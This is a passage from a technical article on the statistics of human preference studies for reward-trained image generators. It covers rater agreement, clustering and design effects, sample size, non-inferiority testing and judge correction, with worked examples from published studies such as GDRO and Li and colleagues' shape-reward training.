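It allows missing votes and different numbers of raters per item. It can also give large disagreements more weight than small ones, for instance by treating a tie as halfway between a win and a loss.

### A worked example

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward that uses fixed rules to check coloured shapes. Three people then judged the same 400 pairs of images, with a tie option. The published table gives these measures for each pair of raters:

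| Raters | Agreement where both chose a winner | Agreement with ties as a label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 84.9% | 76.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 81.9% | 72.0% | 0.44 |
| 2 and 3 | 84.6% | 78.8% | 0.53 |
| Mean | 83.8% | 75.6% | 0.49 |

For raters 1 and 2, rearranging the kappa formula gives chance agreement of (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 52%. Their observed agreement of 76% is therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

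Chance agreement is this high because the votes were lopsided. Based on the published win rates, about 67% of all votes went to the models trained with the new reward, 26% went to their baselines and 7% were ties. Squaring and adding these shares gives a chance agreement of 0.67² + 0.26² + 0.07² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.756 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.49, which matches the published value.

The 83.8% looks better than the 75.6% mainly because it leaves out every pair that either rater called a tie. The published counts also show what kind of disagreement there was:

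| Raters | Same winner | Both tied | Opposite winners | One tied, one chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 298 | 6 | 53 | 43 |
| 1 and 3 | 276 | 12 | 61 | 51 |
| 2 and 3 | 312 | 3 | 57 | 28 |

These counts imply that rater 1 called 48 ties, rater 3 called 27 and rater 2 called only seven. So much of the disagreement came from how readily each rater named a winner rather than from which image they preferred. Both kappas treat a tie against a win as a complete disagreement. If a tie is instead placed halfway between the two possible wins and alpha uses squared distances, a tie against a win counts a quarter as much as opposite winners, and alpha is about 0.56. A study should therefore say how its agreement measure handled ties.

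### Taste, noise and shared mistakes

Agreement can be low because raters have different tastes, even when the data are good. Suppose training gives every image a photographic look, which 60% of people always prefer and 40% always dislike. Two randomly chosen raters will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, which is the level expected by chance, so Fleiss' kappa is zero on average. Every rater is still certain of every vote, and the 60% win rate correctly measures the share of people who prefer the look.

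*MiVE* (2026), a study of video editing, reports an alpha of 0.58 and attributes the disagreement to personal taste rather than confusion, though confused raters could produce the same alpha. Repeating trials with the same raters helps distinguish the two. If raters repeat their own choices 95% of the time but match one another only 60% of the time, they probably have different tastes. If they repeat their own choices only 65% of the time, much of the disagreement is noise.

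Agreement also depends on the images. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) examined some prompts on which three raters had failed to agree, and found that both models had produced relevant images. *LogiStory* (2026), a study of illustrated stories, reports an alpha of 0.60 for aesthetic appeal across eight methods, but 0.86 for a subset of four. Alpha was higher because the smaller comparison left out some methods whose pictures looked alike, not because the raters had become more reliable. An experimenter can therefore raise alpha by choosing easy comparisons.

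Later corrections can also raise the measured agreement between raters. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) collected extra ratings when the original scores for an image differed by two points or more, which reduced the recorded disagreement. The extra ratings may improve the final scores, but agreement should be calculated from the first independent votes. *KnowVis* kept raters from seeing one another's scores and calculated its alpha of 0.72 from the scores given before anyone reviewed the disagreements.

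High agreement among raters doesn't prove that their votes measure the right thing. Raters who see thumbnails may all choose the more vivid picture and miss the same deformed hand. Raters trained to reward detail will agree that a cluttered image is better, even if users would prefer a simple one.

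## Analysing the votes and choosing the sample size

When raters agree closely, a second vote on the same pair of images adds little information. Counting every vote as independent evidence then makes a result look more certain than it is.

### From votes to an interval

Suppose 21 raters compare a trained model with its starting model on 20 prompts, with one pair of images per prompt and forced choice. The trained model wins these numbers of votes out of 21, listed from its worst prompt to its best:

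2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21

The analysis has three steps:

1. Average the votes within each prompt. The worst prompt scores 2/21, or 9.5%, and the best scores 100%.
2. Average the 20 prompt scores to get the win rate, which is 58.6%. Here this equals the share of all votes (246 of 420), but if some prompts had extra votes, averaging by prompt would stop them from counting more.
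3. Resample the prompts. Software draws 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the votes on each. It records the win rate and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those win rates is the interval.

This method, called the bootstrap, gives an interval of about 46.5% to 70.5% here. With only 20 prompts, the bootstrap interval tends to be slightly too narrow. The standard t-interval, calculated from the 20 prompt scores, is 45.4% to 71.8%. Both intervals include 50%, so the study hasn't shown that people prefer the trained model.

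A binomial test on the 420 votes gives a very different result. If the models were equally good and every vote were independent, the trained model would get 210 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 10.2. Its 246 votes are 3.5 standard deviations above that average.

| Analysis | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 420 votes, treated as independent | 53.9% to 63.3% | 0.0005 |
| 20 prompt scores | 45.4% to 71.8% | 0.19 |

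The p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from an even split if the models were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The binomial test gives convincing evidence only about these 20 prompts. The developer wants to know about all the prompts users write, and a different 20 could easily have favoured the starting model.

A simpler alternative is to reduce each prompt to one result. The trained model won the majority on 12 prompts and lost it on eight, which gives a p-value of 0.50 in a sign test, a binomial test on wins and losses. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), a study of systems that edit image prompts, uses sign tests on the prompts with a clear winner and computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping over prompts. With 2,000 prompts, those intervals were only about ±2 points. Reducing each prompt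 to one result discards information, since an 11–10 win counts as much as a 21–0 win.

### Clustering and the design effect

Votes on the same prompt form a cluster, meaning a group of observations that tend to resemble one another. The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of the win rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes on each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. ρ is 0 if one rater's choice doesn't help to predict another's, and 1 if raters always agree on each prompt.

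The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance σ², the sum of m votes has variance mσ² plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of votes. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The first factor is the variance for independent votes, and the second is the design effect.

In the example, the estimated ρ is 0.29. If we assume 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7, so the 420 votes carry as much information as 420/7 = 60 independent ones. For forced-choice votes, Fleiss' kappa is close to ρ, so experimenters can estimate the design effect from the agreement between raters in a pilot or an earlier study.

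The same problem affects tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for this clustering tripled the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) on one reading test.

Prompts can also form clusters, for example when an experimenter fills in one template with 50 different animals. Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped test questions by subject, with about 859 in each group. The median correlation was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.9, and for one pair of models it was 31.5. If a study uses templates, the bootstrap should resample whole templates rather than single prompts.

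### More prompts or more raters

With ρ = 0.3, extra votes on the same prompts soon stop helping:

| Design | Votes | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 21 votes each | 420 | 60 |
| 20 prompts, 42 votes each | 840 | 63 |
| 40 prompts, 21 votes each | 840 | 120 |
| 420 prompts, 1 vote each | 420 | 420 |

Even with unlimited votes, 20 prompts can't provide more information than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent votes. The last row assumes that the raters' personal tastes don't add further correlation.

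One comparison by Li and colleagues had the same win rate as the invented study, 58.6%. They collected only slightly more votes than the invented study, 480, but spread them over 160 prompts with three votes each. Their prompt-level interval was 52.6% to 64.6%, half as wide as the invented study's.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result for ratings of documents. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n items than with two ratings on each of n/2 items.

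More ratings per item can be the better choice for other measures. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings. Extra items helped more when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, but extra ratings per item helped more when they measured the average size of the error, because every small change in an item's average affects that measure. A win rate is more like the count. A study still needs several votes on some prompts to measure agreement, but three are usually enough.

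### When the raters are a sample too

Resampling only the prompts keeps the same raters every time, so the interval doesn't allow for a different group having different tastes. This matters when a few people judge many prompts. If every rater judges every prompt, the variance of the win rate is approximately:

σ² × [ρ_P/P + ρ_R/R + (1 − ρ_P − ρ_R)/(P × R)]

P is the number of prompts and R is the number of raters. ρ_P is the correlation between two raters' votes on the same prompt, and ρ_R is the correlation between one rater's votes on two prompts. Suppose ρ_P is 0.3 and ρ_R is 0.1, so raters' personal win rates vary with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The invented study's 420 votes are then equivalent to about 47 independent votes rather than 60. If three raters each judge 400 prompts, their 1,200 votes are equivalent to only about 29 independent votes.

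Li and colleagues bootstrapped only over prompts, so their intervals describe how their three raters would judge new prompts. All three raters favoured the newly trained models on every prompt set, which is reassuring, but three people are a weak basis for claims about users in general.

There are two common ways to allow for both sources of variation. Homan and colleagues mention the pigeonhole bootstrap, which resamples prompts and raters separately. If one resample includes a prompt twice and a rater three times, that rater's vote on that prompt counts six times. The other way is a model with random effects:

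log odds that rater j picks the trained model on prompt i = β + u_i + v_j

Here u_i is how much prompt i shifts the log odds towards the trained model, and v_j is the same shift for rater j. The statistical model treats both as random draws from wider populations. β is the log odds that the trained model wins for a typical prompt and rater, and the win rate it implies differs slightly from the average win rate. If β is 0.5 and the combined standard deviation of u and v is 1.2, the win rate is 62% for a typical prompt and rater but about 60% on average.

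Accounting for variation between raters can change the planned sample size as well as the confidence interval. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rose when the analysis accounted for the same raters judging multiple items. For one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. Resampling only prompts is reasonable if each rater casts just a few votes, or if the claim concerns only the people who took part.

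Raters who vote far more than others can skew the result. Suppose one enthusiast casts 200 votes and prefers the trained model 70% of the time, while 20 other people cast 10 votes each and are evenly split. The trained model wins 60% of all votes, but only 51% if each person counts equally. However, equal weighting gives someone who cast two votes as much influence as someone who cast 100. Setting a cap on votes per rater in advance avoids most of the problem. In *Imagen 3*, each rater provided only about 2% of the ratings in any one study.

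### How many votes to collect

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. We can work out how many independent decisive votes a sign test needs for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

If the models are equally good, the trained model's share of n votes has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The test finds a significant win when the share exceeds 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n. If the true win rate is p, the share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). It exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold is 0.842 standard deviations below p:

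p − 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.5 + 0.98/√n

Solving for n gives:

n = [(0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True decisive win rate | Independent decisive votes | Comparisons if 30% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 67 |
| 60% | 194 | 277 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,118 |
| 52% | 4,905 | 7,007 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. A study equivalent to 60 independent votes, like the invented example, has about a 34% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%.

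*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a shorter approximation for 90% power, n = 2.63/(p − 0.5)², which comes to 263 votes for a 60% win rate. Lee also found that ties are more common when models are close. Among pairs of chatbots on Arena, the median tie rate was 11% overall but 21% for pairs within ten points of even. Researchers looking for a small difference should therefore plan for more ties than they would when comparing two very different models.

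These figures are for independent votes, so a real study has to multiply them by its design effect. For a true win rate of 60% and ρ = 0.3:

| Votes per prompt | Design effect | Prompts needed | Total decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 104 | 312 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 86 | 430 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 65 | 1,365 |

With fewer than about 58 prompts, no number of votes would be enough.

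Lee suggests estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in 50 votes implies a full study of 731 votes. But 50 votes give a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true win rate could easily be 50% or 65%. A pilot is better for estimating the tie rate and ρ. Instead of estimating the lead, the experimenter can choose the smallest lead that would matter to users and plan the study to detect it.

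### Showing that quality was kept

A result that is not significant may mean that the models are equally good or that the study was too small. Some researchers still read it as proof of no harm, as Startsev and colleagues did for prompt match. The interval for the difference is more informative. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), people judged single images from a reward-trained model correct on 77.6% of 398 prompts. When an automatic picker chose the best of 16 images from the base model, 75.4% were correct. The difference was not significant, but the interval ran from the picked images being 7.0 points worse to their being 2.5 points better.

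A non-inferiority test deals with this by asking whether the trained model could be worse by more than a stated margin. Suppose the margin is five points on the win rate, with each tie counted as half a win. The trained model passes if the whole 95% interval is above 45%. Two studies with the same win rate can then lead to different conclusions:

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, one vote each | 100 | 600 |
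| Wins, losses, ties | 32, 34, 34 | 192, 204, 204 |
| Win rate | 49% | 49% |
| 95% interval | 41.0% to 57.0% | 45.8% to 52.2% |
| Significantly different from 50%? | No | No |
| Worse by less than five points? | Not shown | Yes |

The interval is calculated by scoring each comparison as 1, 0.5 or 0. In both studies the variance of these scores is (32 × 1 + 34 × 0.25)/100 − 0.49² = 0.165. For the large study, the standard error is √(0.165/600), or 1.66 points, and 1.96 times that is 3.2 points.

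Researchers have to choose the margin before they collect votes, and give a reason for its size. A five-point margin is less strict than it may sound, because it allows a win rate as low as 45%. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model then loses ten more comparisons in every 100 than it wins. If 34 are ties, it wins 28 and loses 38. Some developers may accept this in exchange for much better spelling, and others may not.

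If the models are truly equal and 34% of votes are ties, a study needs about 518 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of passing. If the trained model's true win rate is 49%, it needs about 809.

Careless votes pull the win rate toward 50%, which makes this test easier to pass. If 30% of votes are random, a trained model that would win only 43% of careful votes wins 45.1% of all votes, just inside the margin. To guard against this, the experimenter can include images from a visibly damaged checkpoint. If raters don't clearly reject those images, their votes can't show that training did no harm.

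An equivalence test adds an upper limit, so the interval must lie between 45% and 55%. It typically uses a 90% interval, because it consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each. The test suits a claim that two training methods are equally good. The lower limit is enough for a claim of no harm.

### Many criteria and checkpoints

When a study tests several criteria, Holm's method limits the risk of even one false alarm. The analyst orders the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/k, the second with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before that point are called significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. Using the same ordering, the analyst finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/k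 and calls the first i results significant.

Suppose six criteria give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. Holm's method keeps only the first, because 0.011 is above 0.05/5 = 0.01. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all four, because 0.03 is below 0.05 × 4/6 = 0.033. Holm's method is safer when any one of the results would support the claim, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for faults to investigate further.

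The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the analyst made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies it to all of them, not just the ones someone chooses to report. Making fewer comparisons also helps. The plan for one human check in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* allowed only three ways of splitting the prompts. A single main criterion chosen in advance needs no correction.

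A claim that the trained model is no worse on any of three criteria needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because all three tests must pass. But if each test has 80% power and the results are independent, all three pass only about 51% of the time. To get 80% power overall, each test needs about 93%.

With checkpoints, it is tempting to compare verdicts instead of win rates. Suppose an early checkpoint wins 58% of votes against the starting model, with an interval of ±7 points, and a later one wins 54%, also ±7. Only the first is significant, but that doesn't show that the images got worse. The analyst needs an interval for the four-point difference. If both checkpoints use the same prompts, Miller's formula for paired results applies:

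SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of prompt scores, the difference is 4 ± 7 points, so there is little evidence of decline. Resampling the same prompts for both checkpoints at once gives a similar interval without the formula.

None of these corrections removes the upward bias in the best checkpoint's win rate, which still needs fresh votes on new prompts.

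### Stopping when the result looks good

Extending a study because it narrowly missed significance raises the risk of a false positive, as does checking the results repeatedly. Testing once halfway through and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, raises that risk to about 8%. With unlimited checks, two equally good models will eventually appear to differ.

An experimenter who wants the option of stopping early can use stricter thresholds for the early checks. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is one standard choice. For a study with a maximum of 500 independent decisive votes and a check after every 100, the trained model would need these win rates to stop:

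| Votes so far | Ordinary 5% test each time | O'Brien-Fleming rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.8% | 72.8% |
| 200 | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| 300 | 55.7% | 57.6% |
| 400 | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| 500 | 54.4% | 54.6% |

The rule keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, with almost no loss of sensitivity at the end. Stopping early can still exaggerate the lead, however. A study that stops after 100 votes will report a win rate of at least 72.8% even if the true rate is 65%, so the report should state when and why voting stopped.

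If a study collects several votes per prompt, it should present the prompts in random order and check the results only after complete batches of prompts. Otherwise the early votes may come from a few prompts that happen to suit one model.

### Combining automatic judges with human votes

An automatic judge can compare thousands of pairs, but adding more pairs doesn't remove its bias. Suppose people prefer the trained model in 45% of pairs. The judge agrees with them on 90% of those pairs, but on only 60% of the pairs where they prefer the baseline, perhaps because it favours vivid colour. The trained model's win rate according to the judge is then 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 62.5%, even though people prefer the baseline in 55% of pairs.

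If a smaller sample of pairs has human votes as well, the analyst can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

corrected win rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the judge's win rate for the trained model, q₁ is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the trained model, and q₀ is how often it agrees with them when they prefer the baseline. In the example, (0.625 + 0.6 − 1)/0.5 gives the true win rate of 45%.

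The correction can be very imprecise, because dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies any error in q₀ and q₁. If the analyst estimates them from 200 human votes, half for each side, the interval is about ±12 points even with unlimited judge votes. Using 200 randomly sampled human votes without the judge would give about ±7 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that this formula gave intervals too wide to be useful, and that several alternatives did better.

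One of the alternatives is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human votes and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample:

estimate = human win rate in the sample + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate in the sample)

Suppose people prefer the trained model in 46% of 200 sampled pairs. The judge prefers it in 64% of those pairs but in 62.5% of all pairs, so the sample slightly favours the trained model. With λ = 0.53, the value that minimises the variance in this example, the estimate is 46% − 0.53 × 1.5 points = 45.2%. The interval shrinks from about ±6.9 to ±5.9 points, which is about what 272 human votes would give without the judge.

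The gain is smaller with a weaker judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model's preferences between chatbot answers matched human votes 68% of the time. If its errors were balanced between the two sides, using it would make 200 human votes only about as informative as 231. The vote-trained image scorers that Liu and colleagues tested had similar accuracy, so they would probably save little human effort.

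Prediction-powered inference requires the human-judged pairs to be a random sample of the pairs the judge scored. Sampling only pairs on which two scorers disagree would violate this requirement unless the analysis weights them correctly. Using earlier votes to choose which pairs people judge also causes problems. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier votes don't affect the sampling, although some newer ones allow for it.

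Lee and colleagues note that their formula allows for a human sample with a different mix of wins and losses. But it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that they can differ sharply between models. Fiedler measured judge quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 when marking one model's answers and 0.38 when marking another's. Using the judge's error rates on one model to correct the results for both can even reverse the result of the comparison.

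Reward training makes this especially likely, because it can steer images toward whatever a scorer overrates. Suppose the judge in the example has a q₀ of 0.8 on an early checkpoint and 0.6 on a late one, but the analyst uses 0.8 for both. The corrected win rate for the late checkpoint would be (0.625 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 61%, although people prefer the trained model only 45% of the time. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own human votes, and the final interval has to include the uncertainty from both the human sample and the judge's votes.

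## Reading the votes beside the reward scores

A win rate and its interval measure whether people prefer the trained model. To judge whether a reward gain is genuine, the experimenter also has to compare the votes with the changes in the proxy reward and any held-out scores. Five combinations come up often:

| Result | What it supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward up, overall preference up | Training improved the images, for these prompts and raters | Whether the model lost variety, which votes on single images miss |
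| Proxy reward up, votes tied | The extra reward brought no overall benefit that people noticed | Whether gains on some prompts cancel losses on others |
| Targeted criterion up, other criteria down | Training improved the skill and damaged something else | Whether people prefer the result overall |
| Proxy reward up, overall preference down | Reward hacking | Whether the models ran with fair settings, and whether raters could see the targeted improvement |
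| Held-out scorer down, overall preference up | The scorer misjudges these images, or it detects a cost that raters accept | Which of the two it is, by asking about visual quality separately |

Here, preference counts as up only if the whole interval for the win rate lies above 50%, with each tie counted as half a win. Votes count as tied only if they pass an equivalence test, which requires the whole interval to lie within a set margin of 50%. With a five-point margin, a study whose interval runs from 44% to 58% meets neither condition, so it is inconclusive and fits none of the rows.

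Studies should report the reward for the images that raters saw as well as for the full test set, because raters see only a small sample of the test prompts. Suppose the proxy reward rose by 0.3 on 1,000 test prompts but by only 0.1 on the 50 pairs that people judged. A tied vote on those pairs would be weak evidence that the larger gain was worthless.

### Better lettering, worse pictures

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained mixed results in *GDRO*. They trained FLUX.1-dev on a text-recognition reward with several methods, including Flow-GRPO, which generates new images throughout training, and their own method, GDRO. GDRO uses 16 images per prompt, generated and scored in advance, and trains the model to favour the higher-scoring images in each group.

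The starting model had an average text score of 0.58. GDRO raised it to 0.87. Flow-GRPO reached 0.87 after 160 steps and 0.95 after 400.

For the human study, the researchers randomly picked 20 image groups, each with one image from the starting model, one from GDRO and one from each Flow-GRPO checkpoint. They asked 21 people to pick a winner in each group for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. Raters could also declare a tie, but only among the three trained models. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts out of 420 votes per criterion:

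| Model | Text score | Text accuracy | Match to the prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, untrained | 0.58 | 8 (1.90%) | 112 (26.67%) | 139 (33.10%) |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 23 (5.48%) | 139 (33.10%) | 142 (33.81%) |
| Flow-GRPO, early | 0.87 | 16 (3.81%) | 71 (16.90%) | 75 (17.86%) |
| Flow-GRPO, late | 0.95 | 26 (6.19%) | 40 (9.52%) | 34 (8.09%) |
| Tie among trained models | – | 347 (82.62%) | 58 (13.81%) | 30 (7.14%) |

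The gain in lettering over the untrained model looks real. FLUX.1 got only eight of the 73 text accuracy votes that named a single winner, when an even split would have given it about 18, and the text score rose by about half on the full test set. The 347 ties among the trained models are weaker evidence, because a rater who thought all four images were spelled correctly had no other option. Those ties probably include some prompts on which FLUX.1 did just as well.

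Flow-GRPO training improved the model's spelling but made its images worse in other ways. The early checkpoint won about half as many quality votes as the untrained model, and the late one about a quarter as many. Votes for how well the images matched the prompt followed the same pattern.

Between the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints, the text score rose from 0.87 to 0.95 with little visible improvement in spelling. Votes for text accuracy rose only from 16 to 26, and most raters saw no difference between the trained models. Votes for quality fell from 75 to 34.

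The researchers' example images suggest how this happened. In one, GDRO produced slanted lettering that people could read, but the text-recognition program gave it only 0.50. Flow-GRPO made the lettering large and straight, which scored 1.0 but crowded out the scene. In another example, a giant banner replaced the map.

The lettering could have improved without this damage. GDRO got nearly twice as many quality votes as the early Flow-GRPO checkpoint, and the comparison is fair because the two had the same text score.

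The votes don't show whether people would accept worse pictures in return for better spelling, because the study had no overall question. Wang and colleagues tried to weigh the two with a formula:

corrected score = text score × (average judge score − 3) + 0.2

The judge, UnifiedReward, rates match to the prompt, coherence and style from 1 to 5. The corrected score was higher for the late Flow-GRPO checkpoint (0.481) than for the untrained model (0.449), although people gave the untrained model four times as many quality votes. This ranking depends on how much weight the formula gives to spelling. An overall vote would have shown how much spelling matters to people.

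### How well the finding holds up

Twenty prompts is a small sample. The study has the same size as the earlier invented example with 21 raters, so if votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, its 420 votes are worth about 60 independent ones. The paper gives no intervals, but under that assumption the gaps in quality votes would have roughly these:

| Comparison | Gap in share of quality votes | Approximate 95% interval |
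|---|---|---|
| Untrained model minus late Flow-GRPO | 25 points | 10 to 40 |
| Untrained model minus early Flow-GRPO | 15 points | −2 to 33 |
| Early minus late Flow-GRPO | 10 points | −3 to 22 |

The damage at the late checkpoint is clear, but the votes alone don't firmly establish that quality fell between the two checkpoints. UnifiedReward's scores fell between them, from 3.18 to 3.05 for style and from 3.29 to 3.12 for match to the prompt. Together, the votes and these scores make a decline likely, though UnifiedReward is only another scorer.

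The two Flow-GRPO checkpoints may have split votes in the four-way choice, since both favour large lettering. Together they received 109 quality votes, still fewer than the untrained model's 139. The untrained model probably split votes with GDRO too, because GDRO keeps most of its image detail. Those two received 281 votes together, so vote splitting is unlikely to explain Flow-GRPO's poor result.

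However, these votes don't give a reliable head-to-head win rate. The 142 votes for GDRO don't show which other model those raters would have put second. If most would have chosen the untrained model, it would beat Flow-GRPO by far more than the published shares suggest.

The unusual tie option also makes the shares hard to compare, because it could take votes away from the trained models but not from the untrained one. Even if all 30 quality ties had gone to the late Flow-GRPO checkpoint, it would have had 64 votes, less than half the untrained model's 139. The early checkpoint would have had 105 if it had received them instead. The untrained model's lead over the early checkpoint on match to the prompt is much less secure, because giving the early checkpoint all 58 ties would put it ahead by 129 to 112.

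Raters also had no way to call GDRO and the untrained model equally good. The two received quality totals of 142 and 139, but with so few prompts, the interval for the gap runs from about −20 to +21 points, which is far too wide to show that GDRO did no harm.

The published description doesn't mention hiding the model names or shuffling the images. Any resulting bias would most likely favour GDRO, the researchers' own method. It seems less likely to explain why the untrained model beat Flow-GRPO. The study's most reliable finding is therefore that the late Flow-GRPO checkpoint made worse pictures than the model it started from.

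### Preferred images with lower scores

Li and colleagues found that people preferred their trained model even though two held-out scores fell. Their rule-based reward for coloured shapes checks, for example, whether three red circles are to the left of two blue squares. Training on 96,000 simple tasks of this kind raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's success rate on benchmark shape tasks from 2.8% to 28.3%.

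The human study compared the shape-trained model with the starting model. It also tested whether images improved when shape tasks replaced half of the training prompts from GenEval2, a successor to GenEval.

Each comparison used 40 prompts from each of five sets, and no prompt appeared in both comparisons. The two images in a pair shared a seed. The three raters gave one overall preference per pair, and the researchers counted each tie as half a win. The table gives the win rates for the models trained on shape tasks, with 95% intervals:

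| Prompt set | Shape tasks alone, against the starting model | GenEval2 with shape tasks, against GenEval2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 93.3% (86.7 to 98.3) | 89.2% (81.7 to 95.4) |
| GenEval2 | 78.8% (67.5 to 88.8) | 62.9% (50.8 to 74.6) |
| GenEval | 62.9% (50.4 to 75.0) | 57.5% (45.0 to 69.6) |
| Text rendering | 69.6% (58.3 to 80.4) | 56.7% (44.6 to 68.8) |
| DrawBench | 75.0% (65.4 to 84.2) | 57.5% (45.4 to 69.2) |
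| The last four together | 71.6% (65.9 to 77.1) | 58.6% (52.6 to 64.6) |

The first comparison is good evidence that training improved the images, because it used the actual starting model and hid which model was which. The gain also extended well beyond coloured shapes. But the natural prompts often specified exact counts, positions or lettering, which are close to the skills the reward trains. The model's GenEval score, for instance, improved most on position and counting. A win on such prompts doesn't show that people would prefer the trained model for an open-ended request, such as one for a cosy reading room.

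In the first comparison, eight of the ten scores other than the proxy reward rose. HPSv3 went from 7.69 to 8.28 and ImageReward from 0.93 to 1.11. But HPSv2.1 fell from 0.300 to 0.294 and the aesthetic score from 5.52 to 5.48. An experimenter who had tracked only those two scores might have suspected reward hacking and stopped training.

Li and colleagues could not calculate intervals for these changes because they had kept only average scores for the starting model. The aesthetic scores also came from different seeds for the two models, while the HPSv2.1 scores used the same seed and 3,200 prompts. In similar comparisons that had intervals, HPSv2.1 differences were precise to within about 0.001, so the fall of 0.006 is probably real.

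One explanation is that the scorers are wrong. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation Beyond Text Image Alignment* that preference scorers built on CLIP, such as HPSv2.1, or on the similar network BLIP wrongly give low scores to images with rich detail. If training had made the images more detailed, this flaw could have lowered their scores even as people liked them more.

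However, one example from the study suggests that the scorers may have detected a real flaw. For one DrawBench prompt, the shape-trained model drew a vase as a flat shape with no shading, which training on flat coloured shapes could plausibly cause. People may still have preferred the trained model because they cared more about getting the right number of objects in the right places than about shading. In that case, the votes and the falling scores would both be right.

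The study had only one preference question, so it can't show which explanation is correct. A separate question about visual quality would help. In the vase example, the model trained on both GenEval2 and shapes produced shading again, and its average HPSv2.1 and aesthetic scores were slightly above the starting model's. This suggests the flatness is a side effect that a different training mix can reduce.

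The second comparison shows a smaller gain, with a preference rate of 58.6%. The estimates for the four sets of natural prompts are all between 56% and 63%. With 40 prompts in each set, the intervals extend about 12 points either way, so three of them include 50%, but they don't rule out a gain. Combining the 160 prompts roughly halves the width of the interval. The results support a modest average gain but are too imprecise to show an improvement in text rendering specifically.

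The second comparison also left out the starting model, so the mixed model could have won only because training damaged it less than the model trained on GenEval2 alone. Most of the GenEval2-only model's scores rose, which makes this less likely.

All ten of the other scores rose in the second comparison, yet the win rate was lower than in the first, where two scores fell. The comparisons used different baselines and prompts, so their win rates don't measure the same thing. Still, counting how many scores improve is a poor way to estimate how much people will prefer the images.

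Li and colleagues also trained a model on harder shape tasks. It solved 46.6% of the benchmark, compared with 28.3% for the model in the human study, but its HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 scores were lower, at 0.291 and 8.00. No people judged its images, so it isn't known whether the additional skill made them worse in a way people would notice.

### Votes on lost variety

Chen and colleagues, who created the benchmark on which reward-trained models drew nearly identical faces, also ran two human studies comparing FLUX.1-dev with four reward-trained versions of it. Three versions used the existing methods Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and SRPO, and the fourth used the team's own method, D²-Align. D²-Align first learns a correction meant to cancel the biases in HPSv2.1's scores, then trains the generator on the corrected scores.

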